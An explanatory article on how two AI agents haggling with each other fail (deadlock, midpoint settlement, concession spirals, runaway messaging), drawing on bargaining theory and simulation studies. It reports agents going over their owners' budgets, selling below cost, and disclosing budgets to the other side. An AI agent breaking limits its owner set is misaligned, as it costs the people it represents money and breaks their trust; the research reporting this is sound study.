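# Failure patterns when two AI agents haggle with each other

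## How two agents haggle, and four ways it goes wrong

In agent-to-agent haggling, software bargains over a price on behalf of both the buyer and the seller. Each side is represented by an agent, which is a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) with a goal, some tools and permission to act over many steps without a person approving each one. A buyer's agent might try to get a used car for well under the buyer's budget while the seller's agent tries to keep the price near the sticker price. The two agents write to each other in ordinary language until they agree, one refuses, or the program around them stops the exchange.

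Two AI agents that haggle often reach sensible deals, but they also fail in four recurring ways. Some pairs repeat the same two offers until a limit cuts them off. Some settle on the halfway point after a single exchange, some make concessions that nobody asked for, and some keep writing long after the price has stopped changing.

The main argument for putting agents on both sides of a deal is that it lowers costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) start from transaction costs, which are the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Much of that expense is human labour, and software can do the same work for very little per extra deal. The economists expect agents to take over bargaining that people now do themselves or hire out, and to attempt tasks that weren't worth the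 trouble before. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect that, on the current course, a large market of agents will emerge spontaneously and operate too fast for people to oversee directly.

Companies have begun using AI agents to negotiate. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), described agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let agents trade for its own staff in *Project Deal* (2026) and trade books for them in *Project Swap* (2026). In *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), the Swedish journalist Colliander cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how a representative can be loyal to a client without disregarding the other party's interests. The uses being considered include negotiating prices,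 salaries and customer-service disputes.

### The parts of a haggle

*From Chats to Markets* (2026), which presents a test environment for trading agents, describes the usual design as a "multi-round language game" with a cap on the number of rounds. The agents take turns, and each message depends on the sender's private information, the product, market conditions that both sides know, and all earlier messages.

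In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over 100 real products, including a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. Both agents know the retail price, but only the seller's agent knows the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knows the budget. Each agent gets this information in a prompt, the written instructions a model reads before the first message. The buyer's agent is told to get the lowest possible price and never go over budget. The seller's agent is told to get the highest possible price and never sell below wholesale. Both are told to write short, natural messages that don't reveal their strategy.

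A program called the harness carries messages between the two models, counts the rounds and decides when the haggle has ended. In the experiment, the buyer's agent opens, and from then on the harness makes two extra calls to a language model in each round. One extracts the current price from the conversation, and the other, the judge, classifies the buyer's latest message as acceptance, rejection or continuation. An acceptance makes the current price the sale price, and a rejection ends the haggle without a sale. If neither has happened after 30 rounds, the harness stops the exchange and records a rejection.

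In this harness, the judge considers only the buyer's intent, so a seller's agent that has named its final price cannot end the conversation by itself. The judge also has no category for a stalled negotiation, so a counter-offer counts as continuation even if the same agent made the same offer ten messages earlier.

Other experimenters test for agreement more strictly. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), where one seller's agent deals with several buyers, a sale closes only when the item and price both match an offer the buyer has already made. Such rules make up the protocol, which sets what messages the agents may send, in what order, and which messages are binding or end the exchange. A matching rule removes the risk that a judge mistakes politeness for consent, but it adds a smaller risk that two agents agree in words and then fail to close the sale because one entered the wrong figure.

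### What there is to bargain over

A party's reservation price is the worst price it may accept, which is a minimum for a seller and a maximum for a buyer. Suppose a seller will take no less than 70 for a lamp and a buyer will pay no more than 90. The prices from 70 to 90 form the bargaining range, and a deal at any of them leaves neither side worse off than no deal.

The price within the range determines how much each side gains, but not the total. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 90 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 70, which always add up to 20. Moving the price from 80 to 79 transfers one unit from the seller to the buyer, and the cost of the messages needed to move it comes out of the 20.

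If the buyer's maximum were 60, the range would be empty and the right outcome would be no deal. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included this case by running each haggle with five budgets, ranging from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. With a budget halfway between wholesale and retail, the Camry has a bargaining range about $2,700 wide. The lowest budget is about $4,300 below the seller's minimum, so no deal can respect both limits.

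Each agent knows only its own end of the range, which can block a trade even when both mean to be fair. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that both aim to split the gains equally but have different estimates of what the good is worth. In the lamp example, a seller's agent that puts the buyer's value at 110 would compute a fair price of 90. The buyer's agent, knowing that the value is 90, would compute 80 if it guessed the seller's minimum correctly. If each agent's owner has forbidden it to depart from the price it considers fair, they make no deal, although the range is 20 wide.

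### What a person brings without being asked

People haggling at a market stall have reasons to stop that nobody has to write down. They get tired of going over the same ground, and they have better things to do than spend an afternoon on the last two dollars. They feel embarrassed saying the same sentence to someone's face for the fifth time. The buyer can also walk away, which ends the haggling and sometimes prompts the seller to call out a better price.

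Agents don't get tired. The fortieth message takes more computing than the first because there is more text to read, but nothing in the model makes it stop. As Shahidi and colleagues point out, classic models of bargaining assume that delay hurts, and an agent's owner may still dislike delay. The agent itself is limited by the cost of computing, which keeps falling. They therefore expect agents to start earlier and hold out longer, for instance by opening talks in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. This is partly a benefit, since an agent that can fail repeatedly with little loss may find a deal that a tired person would have missed. Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion. Job applications have become so easy to send that many firms now report receiving several times as many as in earlier years.

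Only the prompt could make an agent embarrassed to repeat an offer. Zhu and colleagues prompted their agents to write brief, natural messages but did not discourage them from repeating offers.

The buyer's agent in that experiment can refuse a deal, and its prompt requires it to refuse any price above the budget. But the prompt leaves out the reasons a person would have for walking away. It describes one product from one seller, so the agent has nowhere else to buy. It also doesn't mention the 30-round limit or set any penalty for haggling longer.

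Checking in with the owner from time to time would restore some of these brakes. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about the same Financial Times report, lists the frequency of such check-ins among the questions Anthropic is weighing. Each check-in takes some of the attention that the agent was supposed to save its owner, so the agent cannot always ask.

### Four patterns

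A haggle has degenerated when its outcome no longer depends on what the parties value, or when it costs more than the parties could gain. A simple check for the first condition is to change the reservation prices, keep the opening offers the same, and see whether the outcome changes.

The first pattern is deadlock, in which the haggle reaches its round limit, or would run on without one, with neither an agreement nor an explicit refusal. Usually the agents are in a repetitive loop, a stretch of messages that restates earlier offers or arguments and changes nothing. In the lamp example, with limits of 70 and 90, the buyer's agent writes, "I can do 78, that's my best." The seller's agent answers, "I appreciate that, but 82 is my final price." The buyer's agent replies, "I understand. Would you consider 78?" and gets back, "As I mentioned, 82 is the lowest I can go." Either price would suit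 both owners, and every further round reduces a gain that is already available. With an empty range, the same loop wastes less because there was no deal to lose, but a refusal in the second message would have avoided the rest of the exchange.

Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the deadlocks to agents that fixated on keeping the negotiation going. Buyer agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a minimum, especially when a weaker model had a low budget. The harness records a deadlock as a rejection, so the deal count doesn't show whether a buyer sensibly declined or never stopped asking. The researchers therefore had to count deadlocks by reading the transcripts by hand.

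In midpoint settlement, the two agents agree halfway between their latest offers without having exchanged any information about value, so the price depends on how boldly each side opens and not on their reservation prices. In the lamp example, the seller's agent asks 100, the buyer's agent offers 60, and they split the difference at 80. This looks fair because 80 is also the middle of the bargaining range, 70 to 90, but that is a coincidence. Had the seller's agent opened at 120, the same habit would have produced 90 and left the buyer with no gain. Had the seller's true minimum been 85, the price would still have been 80, and the seller would have lost 5 on the sale. *Project Deal* includes a real case, in which a folding bike offered at $75 drew a bid of $55 and sold for $65.

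In a concession spiral, the agents move for the wrong reason, each conceding because the other just did. A concession is a move from one's own last offer towards the other side's, and each one draws another at least as large until the offers cross or someone breaks a limit. Suppose the seller's agent is asking 95 for the lamp and the buyer's agent has bid 60. "You've been so reasonable, I'll come up to 67," writes the buyer's agent. "Then let me meet you with 85," the seller's agent replies. "That's generous. I can stretch to 80." "In that case, 70." The steps are 7, 10, 13 and 15. The last takes the asking price below the buyer's bid, so the seller's agent has turned down 80 and asked for 70, its owner's minimum. The price depended on whose turn it was when the offers crossed.

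One more step would have broken the seller's limit, and a model can fail to follow a limit written into its prompt. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a case from the Zhu experiment in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent bargained the price down but accepted at $900. This was not necessarily a spiral, but it shows that a limit alone may not stop a spiral. Jiaxin Pei, a co-author of the study, said at the time that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase, a judgement based on models from 2025 and earlier.

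In runaway messaging, the agents keep sending messages after these have stopped affecting the outcome. This can happen after a good deal, so a table of results would list the haggle as a success. For example, the lamp is sold at 80, and the seller's agent writes, "Confirmed, collection on Friday." The buyer's agent replies, "Great, thank you for confirming!" The seller's agent answers, "You're welcome! I've noted that we are both confirmed," and the buyer's agent writes, "Perfect, I've noted that too." Neither agent has a reason to stop replying first, and if the harness gives the other side a turn after every message, politeness is enough to keep them going.

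The bill also grows faster than the conversation, because a model normally processes the whole transcript each time it writes a message. If every message is *m* tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), then *n* messages require processing about *m* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of earlier text. At 100 tokens per message, that is 43,500 tokens for 30 messages and nearly 4.5 million for 300, about a hundred times as many tokens for a conversation ten times as long. Providers may charge less for text that the model has already processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't remove the growth. Running many haggles at once can also add messages. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to ask for many quotes in parallel, and if a buyer wants only one lamp, all but one of the sellers' agents will answer without making a sale.

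A short haggle does not by itself indicate any of this. If the seller's agent opens at 72, a buyer with a maximum of 90 gains 18 by accepting at once and could gain at most 2 more by haggling. If the buyer's maximum is 60, a prompt refusal is the best available result. A transcript that reads "80?", "Deal" may or may not reflect good judgement, depending on the two sides' reservation prices, which it doesn't show. An experimenter who sets both prices can tell the cases apart. In an open market, observers and even the owners themselves often have to guess the owners' true limits.

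## What bargaining theory predicts for two tireless parties

Decades before anyone could build a tireless bargainer, economists worked out how two of them should behave. In their standard model, the parties can bargain for any number of rounds and never get bored or embarrassed. The model still predicts a definite price, provided that each party loses something by waiting, but two agents that exchange messages in seconds lose very little by waiting.

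### Why delay has to cost something

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who must agree on how to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, the other accepts or makes a counter-proposal, and this can continue forever. Each player has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one unit received a round later. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 would rather have 0.91 now than 1 in the next round.

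The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon at any point in the game. This rules out empty threats. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, regard a threat as "mere bombast" unless the player who makes it would gain by carrying it out. In the looping haggle over the lamp, where the seller's minimum is 70 and the buyer's maximum is 90, the seller calls 82 its final price and the buyer calls 78 its best. Either would do better to take the other's price than to lose the deal, so neither would gain by carrying out its threat to walk away.

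Two equations give the price. Let *x* be the first player's share when the first player proposes, and *y* the second player's share when the second player proposes. The second player accepts anything worth at least as much as waiting one round, which is *d2* × *y*, so *x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the share of whoever moves first:

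*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*)

The players settle on the first offer because each can work out where further haggling would lead. If the seller's agent makes the first offer on the lamp and both discount factors are 0.9, the seller gets 53% of the 20-unit bargaining range and the price is 80.53. If the seller's discount factor rises to 0.99 and the buyer's stays at 0.9, the seller gets 92% and the price is 88.35.

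If both discount factors are exactly 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no price. A party that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to accept today's offer when it could ask again tomorrow. Binmore and his co-authors cite the economist Cross's 1969 remark that if the date of an agreement didn't matter, reaching one wouldn't matter either.

Very small losses from delay are enough to determine a price, but small changes in those losses can move it a lot. As the time between offers shrinks, the first player's share approaches *r2* / (*r1* + *r2*), where *r1* and *r2* are the rates at which the first and second players lose value by waiting. A seller who loses 1% a day against a buyer who loses 2% gets two thirds of the range. The seller gets the same share if the rates are 0.0001% and 0.0002%, so the price can depend on the ratio between two losses too small for either owner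 to notice.

Prices also come in whole cents, which can undo the result. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two players divide a dollar into whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Waiting a round then costs less than one cent, so a player who expects to get one cent more in the next round should always refuse. They judged that this case would be rare because people usually perceive differences in money more finely than differences in delay. Among agents it would be common, because their delays are so short. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a ten-second delay on a bargaining range of $2,700, like the one for the Toyota Camry in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

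Each message still costs money to compute. Rubinstein also solved the game for players who pay a fixed cost per round. If the first player's cost is lower, the first player gets everything. If it is higher, the first player gets only an amount equal to the other's cost. When the two costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and if the costs are also small, in some of those equilibria the players refuse offers before they agree. Messages cost about the same for two agents that run on the same model, so the equal-cost case is the closest to theirs. The match is loose because later messages cost more than earlier ones, and an agent can take the cost into account only if it knows about it.

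In the model, being able to walk away also affects the price only if the buyer can get a better deal elsewhere. Suppose both sides are equally and extremely patient, so that the lamp would sell for about 80 and the buyer would gain 10. If another shop sells the same lamp for 85, the buyer would gain only 5 there, and the price stays at about 80. If the other shop charges 75, the buyer would gain 15 there, and the price falls to 75. An agent therefore gains no bargaining power from a prompt that lets it leave if it has no better alternative.

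Small changes to the exit rules matter too. In the version above, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues report that the economist Shaked found several equilibria when a player can instead leave after the other side's refusal. The threat of a final offer works in only some of them. The harness's rules for who may end a haggle, and when, therefore help determine the price.

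In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Google researchers Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) compared Rubinstein's formula with real agents. They had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model from 2023, haggle with full knowledge of each other's limits. The seller, who moved first, took about 78% of the range when the prompts described both agents as busy and keen to close quickly, and about 63% when the prompts described them as patient. In Rubinstein's formula, those shares correspond to discount factors of 0.28 and 0.59.

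The direction matches the theory, but the numbers are hard to interpret as real impatience. An agent with a discount factor of 0.59 would give up 41% of its gain to avoid one more round, yet nothing in the experiment penalized the agents for taking more rounds. A tendency to stay close to the seller's opening price could produce the same bias. The formula also implies that each side's share doesn't depend on how much there is to divide. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, tested this with agents running on OpenAI models by tripling the profit margin from 30 to 90. The buyer's share stayed fairly stable for the strongest model, GPT-5.2, but rose for GPT-5-mini and even more for GPT-4o-mini.

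### Some failed deals are nobody's fault

Rubinstein's players know each other's values, but most owners who send an agent to haggle don't know the other side's. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. The possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that there is anything to gain. The paper proves that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. The proof assumes that both parties act in their own interest and are free to stay out, and that no outsider pays a subsidy.

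*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a short argument for the result. A broker could make honesty the best choice for both sides by charging the buyer the seller's stated minimum and paying the seller the buyer's stated maximum. For the lamp, the buyer would pay 70 and the seller would receive 90. Neither side can get a better price by lying, because its own statement affects only whether the trade happens. But each side gains 20 from a trade that creates only 20 in total, so the broker is 20 short. The broker could charge both sides a fee for taking part, but a side that expects to gain little will refuse to pay much, and the fees never cover the shortfall.

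The loss can be large. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best possible procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Ausubel and colleagues calculated that this procedure captures 84% of the available gains. The missed trades are individually small, but they occur in 7 out of 32 pairings, or 44% of those where a trade would have been worthwhile.

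A simple procedure reaches this optimum. Both sides write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 25, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 8.33. For the lamp, where the seller's limit is 70 and the buyer's is 90, the seller asks 71.67 and the buyer bids 68.33. They don't trade, even though neither has made a mistake and any price between 70 and 90 would have benefited both.

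Afterwards, each side can infer from the other's bid that a deal was possible. Ausubel and colleagues stress that the procedure works only if the parties are committed to walking away from a gain they both know about. If they expected a second attempt, they would bid differently in the first. A person who leaves a shop may not come back, but an agent can reopen the conversation with almost no effort, so the commitment would have to come from the protocol.

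Delay can be informative when the parties lose something by waiting. A seller with a minimum of 88 gains little from selling the lamp and so loses little by waiting, whereas a seller with a minimum of 70 loses more. Holding out is therefore some evidence of a high minimum, and in the theory, damaging disputes such as strikes let a party prove the strength of its position. Tireless agents lose nothing by waiting, so every seller can hold out equally long, the hundredth refusal is no better as evidence than the first, and a long haggle serves no purpose.

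The theorem justifies only some failures to trade. In the example, the best procedure is immediate, so the parties trade at once or not at all. That can justify a prompt refusal over a narrow range, but not thirty rounds of the same two offers. The theorem also doesn't apply when both sides know that a gain exists. If every possible seller's minimum is below every possible buyer's maximum, a fixed price between them always works. Competition also reduces the loss, which shrinks roughly with the square of the number of traders on each side.

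A used car is a harder case, because the seller knows more about its condition, which affects its worth to the buyer. Suppose the buyer would always value the car at 1.5 times what the seller does, and the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Every trade would be worthwhile, yet no voluntary procedure produces any. At a price of 60, for example, only sellers who value their cars at 60 or less will sell, and they value them at 30 on average. Those cars are worth 45 on average to the buyer, who would therefore lose on average by paying 60.

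The old Gemini agents traded surprisingly often compared with these theoretical limits. Deng and colleagues found that agents who didn't know each other's limits closed 91.8% of the haggles in which the buyer's value was above the seller's cost, and captured 92.7% of the possible gains. The comparison with 84% is rough, since the agents had no information about the likely values and the values came in steps of 100. The theorem also applies only to parties that bargain as well as they can, and agents that concede too easily can trade more often at their owners' expense. In about 5% of the haggles where the buyer's value was below the seller's cost, these agents made a deal anyway, so at least one of them broke its limit.

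Some of their failures were reasonable gambles. In one transcript, the seller's agent had a minimum of $1,000 and turned down offers of $1,000 and then $1,050. It asked for $1,200, and the buyer's agent, whose maximum was $1,100, ended the conversation. Refusing $1,050 was a mistake given both limits, but the seller's agent couldn't see the buyer's limit, and a buyer with a maximum of $1,500 might have paid $1,200.

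### When each concession answers the last one

Rubinstein's players look ahead to what would follow a refusal. An agent that mainly reacts to the latest message might instead base the size of its concession on the one it has just received. As a toy model, suppose each concession is a fixed multiple, called the gain, of the other side's last one. The seller's agent asks 100, and the buyer's agent bids 60 and then makes the first concession, of 4.

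| Gain | Concessions in order, buyer first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, … | They add up to 8, and the haggle stalls with 32 still between the offers |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, … | The offers meet at 80 on the tenth move |
| 1.2 | 4, 4.80, 5.76, 6.91, 8.29, 9.95, 11.94 | The gap closes on the seventh move, which overshoots by 11.66 |

At a gain of 0.5, both agents concede at every turn but never reach a deal. The bid approaches 65.33 and the ask approaches 97.33. If the agents use whole numbers, their concessions shrink from 4 to 2 to 1 and then stop, leaving the buyer's agent at 65 and the seller's agent at 98. If the harness keeps giving them turns, they can only repeat those offers. A repetitive loop can therefore start without either agent having decided to be stubborn.

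For a gain *g* below 1, the concessions add up to at most 4 / (1 − *g*), so they can cover a gap of 40 only if the gain is above 0.9. If the first concession is 10 instead of 4, any gain above 0.75 is enough.

At a gain of 1.2, the bid and ask converge normally until the last move. After six moves the bid is 78.05 and the ask is 78.33. The buyer's agent then answers a concession of 9.95 with one of 11.94 and bids 90.00, well above the ask. This would not have happened if the agent had first checked whether the seller's price was at least as good as its own planned offer, and accepted it if so. A spiral causes harm when concessions grow and the agents also fail to make this comparison. In the lamp spiral described earlier, with steps of 7, 10, 13 and 15, the gains were 1.43, 1.30 and 1.15.

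If the two agents have different gains, the product of the gains determines whether the concessions die out. Suppose the buyer's agent answers each concession with one 1.5 times as large, and the seller's agent answers with one half as large. The product is 0.75, so the haggling stalls again. By then the buyer's agent has conceded 16 and the seller's agent 8, with 16 still between them. The buyer's larger concessions didn't produce a deal, and they leave the buyer in a worse position if talks later resume from there.

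This arithmetic doesn't include reservation prices, so it gives an agent no reason to stop at its owner's limit. Setting a deadline or requiring each offer to improve on the last would change the arithmetic but wouldn't add the missing information about value.

### Splitting the difference

Agreeing on the midpoint of the opening offers avoids stalls and spirals, but it gives both sides a reason to open with absurd offers. Each extra unit in an opening offer moves the result by half a unit, so against a bid of 60, raising the opening ask from 100 to 140 lifts the price from 80 to 100. A buyer's agent that foresees this can bid 20 instead, which brings the price back to 80.

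The sealed-offer game also splits the difference, but in that game an extreme offer from either side raises the risk of no deal. An agent that always accepts the midpoint removes that risk, so the other side has no reason to open moderately.

The outcome is worse if an agent treats the midpoint as a new offer to haggle over. Suppose the buyer's agent has offered 60 and the seller's agent 100, and each moves to the midpoint between the current offers on its turn instead of accepting. The buyer's agent goes first and moves to 80. The seller's agent then comes down to 90, the buyer's agent moves to 85, the seller's agent to 87.50, the buyer's agent to 86.25, and so on towards 86.67. In total, the buyer's agent concedes 20 + 5 + 1.25 + … = 26.67, or two thirds of the original gap.

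If the seller's agent starts, the price approaches 73.33. With the same agents, limits and opening offers, the final price can differ by 13.33 depending only on which agent concedes first. Moving first is an advantage in Rubinstein's game, but here the first agent to move towards the middle concedes twice as much as the other. Each step sounds fair on its own because the agent is offering to meet the other halfway.

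### Simple programs fail in similar ways

None of these failures requires a language model. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes a negotiation rule called MiCRO, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, which researchers introduced in 2022 as a benchmark. The agent ranks all possible offers from best to worst for itself. If the other side has made at least as many different offers as the agent has, the agent proposes the next one on its list. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random. It accepts an offer only if that offer is at least as good for itself as the worst one it is currently willing to make, a check that the agents in the spiral lacked.

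Suppose two such agents haggle over the lamp and may name only whole prices from 60 to 100. The seller's agent starts at 100, the buyer's at 60, and they move one unit at a time until they agree on 80 after 41 offers. But if their limits don't overlap, each agent eventually reaches its limit and repeats old offers. The rule has no step for giving up, so only a deadline or the harness can end the exchange.

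With three agents, the rule can deadlock even when none of them has reached its limit. In the three-party version, all three have to accept an offer, and an agent makes a new one only if every other agent has made at least as many as it has. Say that agents A and C have each made five different offers and agent B has made four:

1. A is waiting for B to catch up, so A repeats an old offer.
2. B is due to make a new offer, but B likes A's repeated offer better than anything it was about to propose, and accepts it.
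3. C rejects the offer. C is also waiting for B, so C repeats an old offer of its own.

B conceded by accepting, but the other two agents count only proposals, so B's count is still four and the cycle can start again. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues fixed this by counting an acceptance as a concession. The two-party version doesn't need the fix because an acceptance ends the haggle.

They then tested the repaired rule against three past winners of an international competition for negotiating programs. MiCRO had the highest average score, 81.4 out of 100, and reached agreement in 92.6% of its sessions. Its lead over the runner-up was under one point and may be chance. Another program, Atlas3, reached agreement in 99% of its sessions but had the lowest score, 75.8, which suggests that how often agents make a deal is a poor measure of how well they negotiate.

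Fairness rules can also block a trade. Xie's model, in which two agents share an idea of fairness but disagree about value, also shows how far their estimates can differ before a deal fails. For example, the seller's agent might leave the buyer 25% of the value it estimates, while the buyer's agent insists on 25% of its own estimate. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 100, it asks 75. If the buyer's agent estimates it at 96, it will pay at most 72, so there is no deal.

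If the seller's agent leaves the buyer exactly the share that the buyer's agent requires, the deal fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate of the value. If either agent is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all deals fail, and making both estimates more accurate doesn't help unless they become identical. Leaving the buyer more than the required share does help. For example, if the seller's agent leaves 30% and the buyer's agent requires only 25%, the sale still goes through when the seller's agent's estimate is up to about 7% higher. Xie also shows that proof of good conduct may not be enough, because the agents can still disagree about the value after the seller's agent proves that it followed its rule exactly. More messages restating the rule can't resolve that disagreement, though evidence about the value could.

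The best-known case of runaway prices involved two sellers on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices day by day and described them in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post that the AI Incident Database has republished. Someone in his laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

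Eisen worked out the pattern from the daily price changes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a percent is an ordinary tactic. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

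Each rule is harmless alone, but together they multiply the price by 1.2684 every day. At that rate, a price of $100 passes $20 million in 52 days. The published prices match both multipliers. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91 and applying the rules in turn gives a bordeebook price of about $3,536,674 after two daily cycles, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles give a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, which the book reached on 18 April.

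Both programs were sellers and neither sent the other a message, so they weren't haggling. But the gain model still applies, because each program set its price at a fixed multiple of the other's and the product of the two multiples was above 1. Neither program had an upper limit on its price. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much.

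## Simulations in which agents fail to stop

In simulated haggles with known reservation prices, small and older models often bargain until they hit the round limit. The strongest models of late 2025 almost always reach a deal when one is possible, but they take more than twice as many rounds as theory calls for. The deal rate, the share of haggles that end in a sale, doesn't measure this delay.

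### Buyers that neither accept nor refuse

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models in their experiment with 100 real products. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025, so the results come from models that are now well behind the best. The researchers define the deadlock rate as the share of all negotiations still unresolved at the 30-round cap, including those where no deal could respect both agents' price limits.

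Weaker buyer models deadlocked most often on low budgets, and the worst was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. In one transcript, the buyer's agent responds to a firm final price by asking for less, and never accepts or rejects it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not recognize when more haggling is futile or when refusing would be better.

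Whether a deadlock loses a sale depends on the budget. For the Toyota Camry, the five budgets create very different bargaining ranges.

| Budget rule | Camry budget | Width of the range | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120% of retail | $32,394 | $10,798 | Deal |
| Retail | $26,995 | $5,399 | Deal |
| Halfway between wholesale and retail | $24,295.50 | $2,699.50 | Deal |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | A single price | Deal at that price, or refusal |
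| 80% of wholesale | $17,276.80 | Empty, $4,319.20 short | Refusal |

With the three largest budgets, both owners could have gained from a sale, so a deadlock means a lost sale. With the smallest budget, the agents should have refused to deal, so a deadlock wastes rounds but doesn't lose a sale. Since deadlocks clustered at low budgets, the overall rate probably reflects wasted rounds more than lost sales.

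At the smallest budget, a deadlock does less harm than a sale, because any sale breaks at least one owner's limit. Most sellers' agents were more likely to sell below cost at this budget than at any other. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of these negotiations. o4-mini occasionally did so too, though it never sold below cost at any other budget.

These lapses make the buyers' persistence look less foolish. The buyer's agent doesn't know the wholesale cost, so it can't tell a true minimum from a bluff, and some sellers' agents did go below their true minimum. The agent also lost nothing by asking again, and in Rubinstein's model, bargainers have no reason to settle if delay doesn't make them worse off. But the agent had instructions in its prompt to reject any price above its budget, so an owner could fairly expect it to stop.

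The deadlock rate also depends on the judge, the model that classifies the buyer's messages. The judge has to check both whether the buyer has said the price is unaffordable and whether the buyer is making a counter-offer, but it can answer with only one word. A message such as "$22,000 is more than I can afford. Would you take $17,000?" does both. If the judge answers "continue", the haggle goes on even though the buyer said the price was unaffordable, as it was instructed to. Some deadlocks may therefore contain refusals that the judge missed.

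### Broken limits, overpayment and early settlement

An agent that accepts the wrong price can cost its owner more than one that never stops haggling. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of haggles and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. No model did this when its budget was at or above the retail price, so all of Qwen2.5-7B's violations came from the three budgets below that price, where its rate was about 20%.

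Newer models did not always respect limits better. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 went over budget in 2.7% of haggles, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in only 0.4%. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini went below wholesale cost in 1.8% of haggles, compared with 0.5% for o3. A language model had estimated the wholesale costs from each product's retail price and specifications, so a sale below cost broke the agent's instructions but does not prove that a real shop would have lost money.

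Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had large budgets. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these haggles and found that the seller's agent often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent answered, and the seller's agent then asked for a price close to that figure. An agent that revealed its $32,394 budget, the largest for the Camry, might accept $30,000 for a car listed at $26,995. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid, but the other four models sometimes did.

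The researchers write that their prompt told buyers not to disclose the budget unless strictly necessary, but the published prompt only forbids revealing "internal thoughts or strategy". An agent could follow that wording and still answer a direct question about money.

Large budgets also led to early settlement. When the budget was at or above the retail price, buyers' agents tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it was below the budget. The average discount from retail was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget than at the most favourable one. Part of that gap arises because low budgets rule out smaller discounts. An agent with only $21,596 for the Camry, for example, can't buy it without a 20% discount. Still, an owner who enters an account balance as the budget may pay more than one who enters a modest target.

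Zhu and colleagues compared seven pairings of models on 39 cases that all seven had completed, and found that the price depended on which models were haggling. The final price averaged 6.1% below retail when DeepSeek-R1 haggled with itself and 17.4% below when it bought from GPT-3.5. Buyers with weaker models paid up to about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

Stanford HAI said sellers lost up to 14% in profit, but the 14% is the fall in the price the buyer paid. At the Camry's prices, the seller's profit would fall by 81%, from about $3,750 with the smaller of the same two discounts to about $715 with the larger.

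Across six of the models, the better bargainers tended to have fewer deadlocks, broken limits and overpayments. The correlation was −0.67, which could easily be chance with only six models.

### Deals that close late

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* measures delay by comparing agents with a rational benchmark. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They bargain over the number of units and the total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each haggled with a copy of themselves, for a total of 2,160 haggles across all models. Both agents knew that if they hadn't agreed after ten rounds, the haggle would end and neither would get anything.

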